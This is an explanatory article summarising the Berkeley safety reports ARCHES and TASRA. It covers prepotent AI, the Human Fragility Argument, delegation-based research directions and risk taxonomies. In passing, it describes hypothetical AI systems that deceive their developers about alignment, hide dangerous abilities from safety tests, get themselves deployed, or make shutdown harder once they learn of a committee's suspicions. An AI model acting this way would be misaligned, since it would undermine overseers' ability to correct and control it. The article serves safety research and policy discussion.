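# ARCHES and TASRA: two Berkeley reports on how AI could endanger humanity

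## Origins of the two reports and the argument they start from

ARCHES and TASRA are two reports on how artificial intelligence (AI) could harm humanity as a whole, or even cause its extinction. Andrew Critch and David Krueger published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* in 2020. ARCHES examines twenty-nine directions of technical research and considers how each might lower the risk of extinction and how it might backfire. In 2023, Critch and Stuart Russell published *TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI*, which sorts large-scale harms by who is responsible and what they intended. Both reports discuss at length harm that comes from many AI systems and many people at once, with nobody in particular to blame.

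### Authors and audiences

Critch was a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. He wrote ARCHES with Krueger, who was at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, so that report is only partly from Berkeley. TASRA is entirely from Berkeley because Critch wrote it with Russell, a computer scientist who also belonged to CHAI.

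A draft of ARCHES existed by 2018, and the finished report came out in June 2020. In the preface, Critch and Krueger wrote that no technical research agenda they knew of discussed existential risk from AI at length. They reviewed five earlier agendas, dated 2014 to 2018, and found no direct discussion of it. The gap was partly a matter of wording, since Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein had warned in 2014 of "catastrophic damage" from powerful AI. Dario Amodei and colleagues deliberately left extreme scenarios out of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) because they thought accidents could be discussed productively without them. Critch had co-written one of the five agendas, and Russell was the lead author of another.

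Critch and Krueger give several reasons for the silence. Computer scientists were not in the habit of writing about the harm their work might do. Researchers whose work bore on extinction could usually explain it in terms of a smaller, more concrete safety problem. And the public knew the idea from science fiction, which put some academics off.

ARCHES is for AI researchers who already had some interest in the problem and wanted to know where to start. It does not try to show that extinction is likely, and it does not rank its twenty-nine research directions. It argues for paying attention by first noting that nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude formula for the chance of something that has never yet happened, then gives a natural extinction in the next century a probability of 1/(100 + 2), or just under 1%. If humans do die out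 this century, the cause will probably be something humans did, though the calculation does not show how likely human-caused extinction is. ARCHES also cites a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, whose pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo humans at every task within 45 years. The median respondent put a 5% probability on an outcome as bad as extinction.

By May 2023 the subject was respectable enough that leading scientists and AI executives signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". At about the same time, two prominent AI researchers, Andrew Ng and Yoshua Bengio, called for concrete accounts of how such harm would come about. Critch (2023) announced TASRA on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, and described the paper as partly a response to that call. He also hoped it would persuade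 people outside his own circle that logically exhaustive arguments are a good way to find risks.

In TASRA, Critch and Russell do not say who the report is for, but they begin with what governments in China, Europe and the United States were doing about AI, and they propose regulation alongside technical work. They object that most research papers on extinction dealt with a single advanced system that had gone wrong. Russell himself had modelled humanity and its machines as one human and one machine in a 2019 book, and he and Critch write in TASRA that this view "is not enough".

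### Existential safety and alignment

*AI alignment* is the problem of making an AI system behave in accordance with the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Critch and Krueger use *existential safety* to mean the prevention of human extinction, and they distinguish it from ordinary AI safety for practical reasons. In their view, the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity's existence, though they did kill and injure people, for example in accidents with self-driving cars. Some remedies for such accidents might also work for far more powerful systems, but others might fail after creating a false sense of security. Problems that aren't considered safety issues, such as who is accountable for an automated decision, could also threaten human survival once the decisions are large enough.

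The word "safety" had meanwhile picked up a second meaning. In a 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, Critch recalled that people worried about extinction had used "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it. He had heard several of them say that navigation for self-driving cars is not really AI safety, which must sound bizarre to an engineer whose job is to stop cars from crashing. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, an essay from the same year, reproduces the passage, and its writer admits to having confused the two meanings. Critch thought that "safety" usually refers to preventing acute events, which happen in one place at one time. He thought extinction might instead play out over years as many parties got in each other's way, and that people tend to call the rules that prevent this "ethics".

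Critch also narrowed the term "existential risk". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did most to popularize it, includes any event that would permanently and drastically curtail the future of intelligent life from Earth, so a stable worldwide tyranny could qualify. Critch used the term only for extinction, which is easier to recognize and which nearly everyone wants to avoid. Even extinction is not fully defined, since Critch and Krueger leave open whether humanity would be extinct if only digital copies of human minds remained. In the interview, Critch suggested "societal-scale risks" for disasters short of extinction, and three years later the phrase appeared in TASRA's title.

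He had more trouble with the term "alignment." Its meaning is fairly clear for one AI system and one user, but with many of each, some people may grow rich while others grow poor, and they will disagree about whether the systems are aligned. One can still ask whether AI led to human extinction without settling that disagreement. AI systems that each serve their own user well could also do fatal damage through side effects, much as most people drive even though nobody wants everyone else to pollute the air. Critch and Krueger therefore organize their research directions by *delegation*, in which one or more people hand tasks to one or more AI systems.

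### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger wanted a name for AI that could end humanity, and they wanted one that did not presuppose a humanlike mind. They settled on *prepotent*, an English word for "very powerful". An AI system or technology is prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth in a way that meets two conditions:

- **Impact.** The transformation would be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
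- **Unstoppability.** No group of humans living at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if all of them suddenly agreed that it should stop. Changing its character does not count as stopping it.

An "AI system" here means any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate or have the same makers. A population of machines can therefore be prepotent even if no single machine is.

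The second condition is strict, so a technology is not prepotent if people could switch it off but never do, whether because they cannot agree to or because too many of them profit from it. On his web page for ARCHES, Critch gives a looser version, in which prepotent AI is "impossible or very difficult" to turn off by coordinated effort, and many more technologies would qualify.

Critch and Krueger answer "probably yes" to whether such a system could be built, since they see no reason to think evolution made humans unsurpassable at controlling their surroundings. They name three capabilities, any one of which might be enough. The first is technological autonomy. A system that outdid the combined efforts of the world's best scientists and engineers could expand its activities as humans expanded theirs, leaving humans in the position of the other animals. The second is replication speed. Machines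 that copied themselves and used up the Earth's resources fast enough would overwhelm any human response, much as a virus can destroy a large organism without being smarter than it. The third is social acumen, the ability to persuade nations to give up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. As a precedent, they cite the part that one man's words played in bringing about the Holocaust.

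Two older terms have related meanings. *Transformative AI*, a term from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, corresponds roughly to the first condition alone, so prepotent AI is transformative AI that people cannot stop. *Superintelligence*, as Bostrom defines it, is an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. Critch and Krueger do not start from superintelligence because a machine might be dangerous without all those abilities, and because Bostrom's reasons for thinking that people could not stop a superintelligence seem to assume that it behaves like a rational agent with goals.

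Critch calls prepotence a "weaker" property than human-level AI or superintelligence. This is right in that prepotence doesn't require such broad abilities, as the virus shows. But it isn't weaker in the strict logical sense, because a machine with human-level abilities and a working off switch is not prepotent. Technological autonomy is also a demanding requirement, since a machine that beats all the world's scientists together is already superhuman across a very large field.

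Prepotent AI need not be fatal. Critch and Krueger use the term *misaligned prepotent AI* (MPAI) for prepotent AI whose deployment would bring about conditions that the human species cannot survive. This sense of "misaligned" is unusual because it depends on whether humanity survives, regardless of whether the AI obeys its owner. A prepotent AI that kills everyone on its owner's orders is therefore misaligned.

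In ARCHES, a *deployment event* is either the release of a technology in one of these categories or the moment when a technology already in use enters one. Each category is a subset of the one before it, so the events must happen in the following order, though they can coincide: T(transformative) ≤ T(prepotent) ≤ T(MPAI).

| Deployment event | What humanity can still do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Perhaps stop or reverse the transformation |
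| Prepotent AI | Perhaps steer the transformation, but not stop or reverse it |
| MPAI | Nothing that would prevent extinction |

*Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a LessWrong post, calls extinction a clear threshold for misalignment but "maybe overly restrictive", since it leaves out some very bad outcomes. A prepotent system that kept a few thousand people alive in misery would not count as misaligned. Critch and Krueger accept that other purposes may call for another threshold. They chose extinction because people can agree on it, and because they suspect that most prepotent AI would be fatal anyway.

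They also point out a gap in the other direction, where humanity might die out although it could have saved itself at every step. They call AI that leads to this outcome "extinctive" and mostly set it aside. That is a lot to set aside in a report so concerned with coordination failures, because such a failure is how people would leave their ability to save themselves unused.

### The Human Fragility Argument

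Critch and Krueger link prepotence to extinction with what they call the Human Fragility Argument. The argument starts from the fact that humans need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, a narrow range of temperature, pressure and radiation, and an environment free of many poisons. Machines already work under the sea, in space and on Mars, where people can survive only with the help of machines.

Prepotent AI, by definition, changes the Earth on a global scale in a way that nobody can undo. The first changes might be harmless, but many kinds of change would eventually violate one of the conditions for human life if they continued and compounded. Each particular route to extinction may be improbable while the chance that at least one occurs is high. As a hypothetical example, if there were ten independent conditions and each had a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten held would be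 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so extinction would be more likely than survival.

Critch and Krueger conclude from this that an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent AI system would most likely be unsurvivable, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would be.

This is the weak step, because developers don't pick AI systems at random. They test what they build, discard what behaves badly, and sell the rest to customers who want to stay alive, so the systems they release are a heavily selected sample. The premise that most possible future states of the Earth are unsurvivable has a similar defect. It counts states without weighting them by probability, and any real transformation starts from an Earth on which eight billion people are alive. The human population grew greatly during the industrial revolution, which the report uses as one yardstick for a sufficiently large transformation.

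A weaker form of the argument survives this. Developers can select only for what they notice. People chose cars and power stations for transport and electricity, and changed the climate without choosing to. Critch and Krueger cite human-made changes to the Earth as potentially fatal side effects, which is a better comparison than the random planet. The people who drove the industrial revolution also had to breathe the air it produced, so they had a reason to clean it up, and they were able to. Prepotent AI would not need the air, and humans could no longer stop whatever was polluting it. Selection by developers therefore lowers the risk by some unknown amount, but the mistakes they miss are permanent.

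Critch and Krueger concede much of this. Their conclusion applies to a prepotent system deployed "absent any effort to render it safe", and they say the danger depends on the distribution from which such systems come, which in turn depends on how much coordinated effort people put into safety. They do not estimate the risk, and they doubt that anyone can without a rigorous theory of global human safety. Existing theory is divided. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that catastrophic failures are to be expected in complex, tightly coupled systems, while research on highly reliable organizations suggests that good managers can run hazardous systems for decades without incident, though it is unclear whether anyone could do so indefinitely. The notice on CHAI's website, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”*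 (2020), overstates the argument when it describes the existential threat from prepotence as "arguably inevitable".

Critch concluded from this, in the Future of Life Institute interview, that people should not make prepotent AI. He considered a machine that refused to let people control it dangerous even if it looked after them very well, because they could no longer control the conditions human life depends on. Critch and Krueger likewise ask why anyone should take the risk when highly beneficial AI need not be prepotent.

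One objection is that the advice defeats itself, because ensuring that nobody ever builds prepotent AI would require an enforcement system that nobody could escape, and such a system itself seems prepotent. Part of the answer is in the definition of prepotence. Humans acting together could repeal a treaty that humans enforce, so even the strictest treaty fails the second condition. The objection does hold against a ban enforced by machines that people cannot recall. Another objection is that prepotent AI might be safer in some respects, because an owner who knew its effects were irrevocable would be more careful about using it. Critch and Krueger do not directly compare the dangers of prepotent and non-prepotent AI. They do allow that humans might one day hand control of the Earth to prepotent AI and survive, if AI researchers as a whole worked hard enough on the problem first.

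## How ARCHES organizes research by who delegates to what

Critch and Krueger sort their twenty-nine research directions by how many people delegate a task and how many AI systems receive it. Each label gives the number of people first, so in single/multi delegation one person hands work to several AI systems, and in multi/single delegation several people share one system. The other combinations are single/single and multi/multi. A "single" stakeholder can also be a company or a government, if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. It is an open question when a real institution meets that condition.

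In every kind of delegation, people need three abilities:

- *Comprehension* is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do.
- *Instruction* is the ability to convey to the system what it should do, whether through code, training data or typed requests.
- *Control* is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for example by shutting the system down.

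Unplugging a machine could count as an instruction that takes effect through the laws of physics, but Critch and Krueger class it as control because it overrides anything people type or say.

ARCHES prefers "delegation" to "alignment" because stakeholders disagree about what counts as aligned and because, with several systems, it is unclear whether the word describes each system or their combined effect. "Delegation" makes sense for any number of people and systems, and it keeps responsibility with the people who delegate. The term doesn't supply a standard of success, so ARCHES still uses human survival as the test.

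### How one user and one system become many

Most technical work on catastrophic risk from AI had dealt with one person and one system. Critch and Krueger doubt that such a situation would last. According to their *multiplicity thesis*, once one stakeholder can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, others will soon have incentives to seek a share of control or to replicate the system. There are four pathways:

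- Outsiders notice how much the system can do and try to own it or share control of it.
- The creators fall out over how to use it, perhaps because they never expected to succeed and settled nothing in advance.
- The creators earn money by selling copies.
- Other research groups see what is possible and build their own version.

The thesis is about incentives, and a developer could resist them, for instance by keeping a system secret. The chatbot market has closely followed the last two pathways. Companies sell the same model to millions of customers, and competitors soon match it.

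It is less clear whether anyone needs to prepare for this in advance. As a reason for optimism, Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which governments signed only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. As reasons for pessimism, they cite the First World War, in which armies had machine guns and mustard gas before they had suitable tactics, and the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. They also imagine half of humanity suddenly thinking a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might flourish, or the fast thinkers might wreck the environment and fight over power before anyone could adapt. Critch and Krueger don't predict which view is right, but they make a value judgement that it is wise to work on multi/multi problems in technical detail before the world needs the answers.

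This complicates the usual advice to solve the simplest problem first. Research on one person and one system teaches researchers things they need for the harder cases. But if it leads to a breakthrough, companies could release several systems that each serve a different customer. Many people and systems would then interact, though nobody designed the systems with each other in mind. Critch and Krueger therefore distinguish *research benefits* from *deployment benefits*. A result in single/single delegation can help later research and still do harm if it reaches the market before anyone understands multi/multi delegation. Society usually learns from premature releases by living through the consequences, which would be impossible after extinction. The two kinds of benefit are hard to separate in practice because a company usually pays for research in order to sell the result.

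### The twenty-nine directions

| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single (12) | 1 transparency and explainability; 2 calibrated confidence reports; 3 formal verification; 4 AI-assisted deliberation; 5 predictive models of bounded rationality | 6 preference learning; 7 human belief inference; 8 human cognitive models | 9 shutdown and handoff methods; 10 corrigibility; 11 deference to humans; 12 generative models of open-source equilibria |
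| Single/multi (8) | 13 rigorous coordination models; 14 interpretable machine language; 15 relationship taxonomy and detection; 16 interpretable hierarchical reporting | 17 hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning; 18 purpose inheritance; 19 human-compatible ethics learning; 20 self-indication uncertainty | none |
| Multi/single (5) | 21 privacy for operating committees | 22 modeling committee deliberation; 23 moderating belief disagreements; 24 resolving planning disagreements | 25 shareable execution control |
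| Multi/multi (4) | 26 capacity oversight criteria | 27 social contract learning | 28 reimplementation security; 29 human-compatible equilibria |

Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let its makers correct it or switch it off. Purpose inheritance concerns whether AI systems created by another AI system will share its original purpose. Self-indication uncertainty is a system's uncertainty about which of its copies it is, such as whether it is running in a test or on a hacker's computer.

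Only nine directions involve several stakeholders, which is few given how soon Critch and Krueger expect many stakeholders to appear. This is partly because they list each direction under the earliest cell where it is useful. Transparency, for example, is listed under an earlier cell although it also helps a committee. Another reason is probably that researchers had worked almost entirely on single/single problems, which *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* suggests is why the later directions are broader and less tied to computer science.

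For single/multi control, Critch and Krueger describe problems but no research directions. A shutdown procedure that is safe for one AI system may be unsafe if all of them use it at once, just as one doctor can safely stay home sick but all the doctors in a hospital can't. A partial shutdown can also be dangerous, as it would be if air traffic controllers stopped work while pilots kept taking off. It is also hard to say what shutting down a system means if it can first send its code to another one.

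The directions follow a common template, which Direction 21, on privacy for committees that oversee an AI system, illustrates. The entry begins with a *social analogue*, colleagues who need to discuss an employee's performance without the employee listening. The *motivation* is that a committee member who suspects a system of being misaligned may be afraid to propose a shutdown, in case the system finds out and makes shutdown harder. Under *actionability*, Critch and Krueger suggest building on encryption and secure rooms. They also suggest adapting methods that stop algorithms from discriminating on certain variables, so that a system would ignore the committee's discussions even if it came across them. The entry ends with *side effects*. If the system never acts on leaked information, the committee may not notice the leaks, and an attacker who disables the safeguard will find the secrets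 the system has accumulated. Critch and Krueger acknowledge but do not resolve a conflict with Direction 22, which would have AI systems model how committees deliberate in order to serve them better.

### Sharing control instead of racing

The research directions that involve several stakeholders have four objectives. The broadest is to help governments, companies and other groups oversee powerful AI together by exchanging reliable information and commitments. Progress on it would support the other three, which are to avoid races by sharing control, to keep each party from taking risks the others would reject, and to build "existential safety systems". These are organizations of people and machines whose main purpose is to protect humanity, such as by monitoring dangerous manufacturing or ordering shutdowns. Anyone who ran such an organization could abuse its power, so many countries would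 demand a say in it. If they couldn't agree, it might never be created.

The argument for sharing control is that it would give competitors less reason to race. Whoever deploys a powerful technology first has the most say in how people use it. If developers designed the system to incorporate the beliefs and values of several parties, each team would lose less by coming second and have less reason to cut corners on safety.

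However, companies that exchange information and commitments can also collude against their customers. Critch and Krueger warn that it may be hard to share control while respecting "the letter and spirit of antitrust laws", and they offer no detailed solution. The Associated Press (September 2026) reported in "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown" that chatbot subscribers accuse the companies' leaders of making an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Joint control of an AI system would involve much closer cooperation than public statements. Two governments could arrange it by treaty, but companies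 would probably need legal protection or at least clear guidance.

They would also have to agree on what the shared system should do. Direction 24 deals with plans that people can accept even though they still disagree about facts or values. For disagreements about facts, it draws on a theorem from *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017). Critch's main motive for that paper was to avert arms races between nations that build separate AI systems because they can't agree on a joint one.

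The theorem concerns *Pareto-optimal* policies, meaning those that nobody can change to one party's advantage without making another party worse off, where each party judges by its own beliefs. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that if everyone has the same beliefs, such a policy maximizes a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, which are numerical measures of how much they value each outcome. The weights stay fixed. Critch and Russell proved that when beliefs differ, the weights have to shift. At each step, the machine should choose the action that maximizes

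w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

Here w is a party's starting weight, P is the probability the party's beliefs assigned to the machine's observations so far, given the machine's actions, and E is the utility the party would now expect from the action. The parties have to negotiate the starting weights.

Suppose that the machine starts by giving Alice's and Bob's interests equal weight, and that Alice gives some event a probability of 0.8 while Bob gives it 0.4. If the event happens, the weights become 0.8 to 0.4, or 2:1 in Alice's favor. If it doesn't, they become 0.2 to 0.6, or 3:1 in Bob's favor. Bayes' rule would update the odds that Alice's picture of the world is correct, rather than Bob's, in the same way.

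Both parties accept this because each expects to win. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, so an even split gives them 20 each. If they agree that Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No machine with fixed weights can give both of them an expected value that high. Small disagreements don't have this effect, because with these values giving one person the whole cake is better than splitting it only if that person's weight is more than double the other's.

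One party will be disappointed, so the agreement is useful only if that party sticks to it. The theorem also assumes that the parties know one another's beliefs and still don't change their own. Such an agreement is a poor way to settle a disagreement about whether the shared system will kill everyone, because anyone who correctly predicted that it would do so would be dead and couldn't benefit. The parties could at most bet on warning signs.

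### Capacity thresholds

Direction 26 is research into what resources a group would need to build prepotent AI, meaning AI that would transform the Earth in a way no one could stop. Regulators could use the findings to decide which groups must register and submit to audits, much as some American farming rules apply only above a certain land area or amount of stored fuel. Critch and Krueger want to separate computing that is obviously safe from computing that requires the developer's own precautions, outside oversight, or a ban.

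Some laws now contain thresholds of this kind. Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

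Both laws measure the computation behind a particular model, but Critch and Krueger wanted to assess everything a group could do with its data, bandwidth and processing power. They also wanted evidence for where to set the threshold. Researchers would measure how computing resources translate into the ability to beat humans or other programs at games, and would eventually develop a theory to predict, without running the contest, which of two systems would dominate. Legislators had no such theory, and neither law forbids a training run for being too large.

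It also matters whether a threshold marks the computation necessary for prepotent AI or only an amount that is sufficient. If nobody can build prepotent AI with less computation than the threshold, regulators can safely ignore everyone below it, but otherwise some groups below it may be dangerous too. Better algorithms achieve more with the same computation, so even a correct minimum will become too high over time. Critch and Krueger also expected developers to stay just under any published limit, as drivers do with speed limits. The European Commission can partly address both problems, since it can change the threshold and designate models that fall below it.

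### Human-compatible equilibria

Direction 29 is to find economic and social roles in which nobody would gain by replacing a human with a machine. As a counterexample, Critch and Krueger describe a business owner who writes her own blog. To keep up with competitors in Google's rankings, she lets a firm that specializes in search results take over the layout, then the headlines and finally the writing, so she no longer has a role as a writer.

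They make the idea precise with *program equilibrium*, which the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player submits a computer program, and the programs play the game. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player would want to replace her own after seeing the opponent's. The more familiar Nash equilibrium is the same condition applied to the players' strategies instead of the programs that play for them.

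In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If either player switched programs, the other's program would betray them, so cooperation is stable. Critch showed in 2019 that programs that aren't identical can also cooperate, by proving things about each other's behavior. A generalization of Löb's theorem, a result in logic, lets them avoid an endless loop in which each reasons about the other's reasoning.

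Critch and Krueger consider a human H, an AI system Q, and a program P that models H. The three form a human-compatible equilibrium if P and Q are in program equilibrium and P predicts very accurately how H would play against Q. Building P remains an open problem. They suggest starting with models from cognitive science as stand-ins for people, then making programs that can reason about each other without getting stuck in a loop.

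This condition is hard to meet because it requires that no other program, however fast or clever, do better than P against Q. Humans are slow, may make worse decisions and can't let others inspect their minds, which makes them harder to trust. The only certain example Critch and Krueger give is a game in which the other side checks whether a player is human and rewards only humans. They leave open whether less artificial examples exist.

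### Reception

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, highlighted ARCHES in issue 103 of his *Alignment Newsletter* but did not cover its research directions. According to a comment on the paper's LessWrong page, including them would have made the summary too long.

Shah discussed the agenda's priorities in a later issue of the Alignment Newsletter, after Critch's interview with the Future of Life Institute. Critch had argued that companies will work on single/single alignment because it is profitable, whereas no one is responsible for preventing harm that has no single culprit. Shah put the chance of existential catastrophe from failures of intent alignment, in which AI systems don't try to do what their users want, at 10% if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing about it. Critch considered the risks from many interacting systems far more important, but Shah was inclined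 to rate them about as important as intent alignment, because governments and regulators already try to manage them. He thought that multi/multi work was more neglected and intent alignment more tractable, and was unsure which to recommend to someone with technical skills.

Critch and Krueger, who wrote ARCHES, disagreed on this point too. In a comment on the newsletter, Krueger doubted that economic incentives would solve single/single delegation well enough or soon enough. His doubt weakens the case for moving researchers from single/single to multi/multi problems, but not the case for studying both.

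ARCHES did not rank its research directions, but five months later Critch (2020) scored ten existing research fields in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He called the scores "entirely subjective". He also used "existential safety" more broadly than ARCHES had, to include risks morally comparable to extinction.

| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety (of 10) | Neglect in 2020 (of 10) |
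|---|---|---|
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6 | 3 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 4 |
| Side-effect minimization | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 4 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 3 |

Critch gave preference learning a low score because he expected companies to use it mainly to sell products and advertisements. He also thought alignment research in general would speed up the release of powerful systems and leave less time for treaties. He rated computational social choice, the study of algorithms for group decisions, much higher. In his view, governments can demand only what seems technically feasible, so researchers can strengthen a future demand by working out in advance how companies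 could meet it. The ranking doesn't depend only on the number of stakeholders, since interpretability, which he classed as single/single, shares first place.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Critch's post that alignment reduces risk directly. If developers can control what their systems try to do, the systems are less likely to do things that nobody wants. He also expected existing institutions to handle many multi/multi problems once they had aligned AI, and he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to improve those institutions. Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant doesn't make society healthier and may hasten its destruction. He wanted outsiders to be able to see that AI systems are fair and beneficial, so that the systems fit into society.

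They disagreed in a similar way about robustness, a system's ability to work in unfamiliar conditions. Critch assumed that companies release a product once it is reliable enough, so better research mostly brings the release date forward. Christiano thought that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so the research would also make the released product more reliable. Critch's low score for robustness depends heavily on his assumption, for which he gave no data.

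Daniel Filan, who had given feedback on ARCHES, thought that Critch was too ready to treat demands for accountability as legitimate. Established companies can capture their regulators, and the resulting rules then treat them leniently and keep out competitors. Filan wanted researchers to support only the demands that deserve support, which requires political judgement as well as technical skill.

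## How the reports classify risks by responsibility and intent

In both reports, Critch and his co-authors classify the ways people could come to release AI that does enormous harm, using a decision tree about whoever built it. The ARCHES tree covers only misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI), which humanity could neither stop nor survive, while the TASRA tree covers any harm on the scale of a society.

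### How MPAI comes to be deployed

Critch and Krueger wrote for AI developers, so every question in their tree is about the developers. A "yes" settles the classification and a "no" leads to the next question:

1. Did no single team have primary responsibility for developing the MPAI? (*uncoordinated development*)
2. Did the team fail to recognize in time that the technology was or would become prepotent? (*unrecognized prepotence*)
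3. Did the team fail to recognize in time that it was or would become misaligned? (*unrecognized misalignment*)
4. Did the deployment happen without the team's permission? (*involuntary deployment*)

If every answer is "no", the team deployed the MPAI knowingly and by choice (*voluntary deployment*).

In one example of uncoordinated development, Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages machine-learning projects online. The system isn't prepotent because it lacks one key ability. Group B then publishes an open-source algorithm, which Group A's system finds and uses to acquire that ability. Neither group built the MPAI alone, and members of both may have seen the danger but had good commercial reasons to carry on. To prevent this, developers would need trusted assessments of what public algorithms and hardware could do in combination. Critch and Krueger call the gradual build-up of such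 ingredients "AI pollution".

A team can miss prepotence in a system it is about to release, or it can release a harmless system and not notice when it becomes prepotent later. Both mistakes make misalignment more likely, because the team designed its safety measures for a weaker system. Critch and Krueger call for a scientific theory for recognizing prepotence. They also warn that safety testing could select for systems that hide dangerous abilities, deliberately or not, if developers hold back every system that displays them.

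In unrecognized misalignment, the team knows how powerful its system is and means to do good with it, but overestimates how well the system is aligned. The system may have deceived the team. The remedy is an alignment discipline that includes ways to detect such deception.

Involuntary deployment can happen in many ways. Staff may release a system by accident, hackers or soldiers may steal it, or a running copy may acquire the goal of getting itself deployed and achieve it. A system already in use can also turn into MPAI through interactions its developers failed to control. Even an unchanged system can become MPAI if a war destroys the resources people need to survive its effects.

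Only someone misguided would deploy MPAI voluntarily. Some people may not care whether humanity survives. A military or terrorist group may believe it can control MPAI and use it to threaten its enemies. A well-meaning developer may be misled by a confusing moral argument, perhaps one that an AI system produced.

The order of the questions affects how a case is classified. Involuntary deployment covers only cases in which the developers knew their system was prepotent. If thieves steal and release a system whose developers never realized it was prepotent, the case counts as unrecognized prepotence, and the classification does not record the theft.

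### Social conditions that make it likelier

Critch and Krueger call these five types Tier 1 risks because each is one causal step from extinction. Their Tier 2 consists of four social conditions that make Tier 1 risks more likely, and they don't claim this list is complete.

Unsafe development races increase all five Tier 1 risks. Teams that rush are more likely to overlook prepotence and misalignment, and they have less time to secure their systems against theft or accidents. A military group that is losing the race might also deploy its system out of desperation. Economic displacement would leave most people unable to bargain for humanity's survival, because machines would do nearly all the work and trade.

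In human enfeeblement, people become physically or mentally weaker because machines do so much for them, and they then mismanage dangerous technologies left by earlier generations. Critch and Krueger want society to keep measuring attention span, literacy, numeracy, working memory and social skills to detect any decline. They add that most research on how technology affects health is observational rather than experimental, so it gives policymakers little to act on.

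The fourth condition is that people become unable to discuss the risk sensibly. The public may learn to ignore warnings after false alarms, and the subject may become partisan, as climate change has. Researchers may keep findings secret because they consider them dangerous, or the association with science fiction may discourage people from discussing the risk. None of the twenty-nine research directions addresses this condition, and Critch and Krueger suggest that social scientists might help.

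### TASRA's five questions

Critch and Russell modelled their tree on *fault tree analysis*, a method safety engineers use to make sure they have considered every way a system can fail. The engineer puts the failure at the root and splits it into branches according to conditions, such as whether a certain part is working or how hot the surroundings are. If the branches at each split cover all the possibilities, the end points, or leaves, together cover every way the failure can happen. In TASRA, the failure at the root is societal-scale harm caused by AI technology.

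| Question about the AI's creators | Type of risk if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is a unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: willful indifference |
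| Are they primarily state actors? | Type 5: criminal weaponization (if yes, Type 6: state weaponization) |

Engineers can also use a fault tree to work out which combinations of faults are enough to cause a failure, and how probable each is. Critch and Russell use the method only to ensure that their categories cover every case, which they point out is easy to achieve. For example, sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case, but it would be useless. Critch and Russell chose accountability because it bears on where to look for new risks and which policies might work.

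Types 2 to 6 depend on what the creators expected or intended, which makes sense only if there is a definite group of creators. Type 1 covers cases where there isn't one. In 2015, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published a taxonomy that sorted dangerous AI by whether the danger arose on purpose, by mistake or from the environment, and by whether it arose before or after deployment. Critch and Russell object that he assumed a unified intention behind each system. When several systems with different makers and objectives cause harm together, there may be no such intention to classify.

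### Mechanisms and remedies for Types 2 to 6

In a **Type 2** risk, an AI system's impact is bigger than expected. In TASRA's example, an advice chatbot does well in a six-month trial, and its makers release an open-source version. More than half of people in their twenties end up using it regularly. The trial had not included groups of friends, and when the bot tells several friends to get some distance from whatever is stressing them, they encourage one another and leave their jobs or colleges together. Critch and Russell recommend professional standards and systems that predict their own impact, avoid large effects outside their assigned domain, and take account of how many copies are running. A bot that persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park gives that person a pleasant walk, but a million copies doing the same would make the park unbearable. Methods for limiting impact were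 still at an early stage in 2023, and nobody had applied them to language systems.

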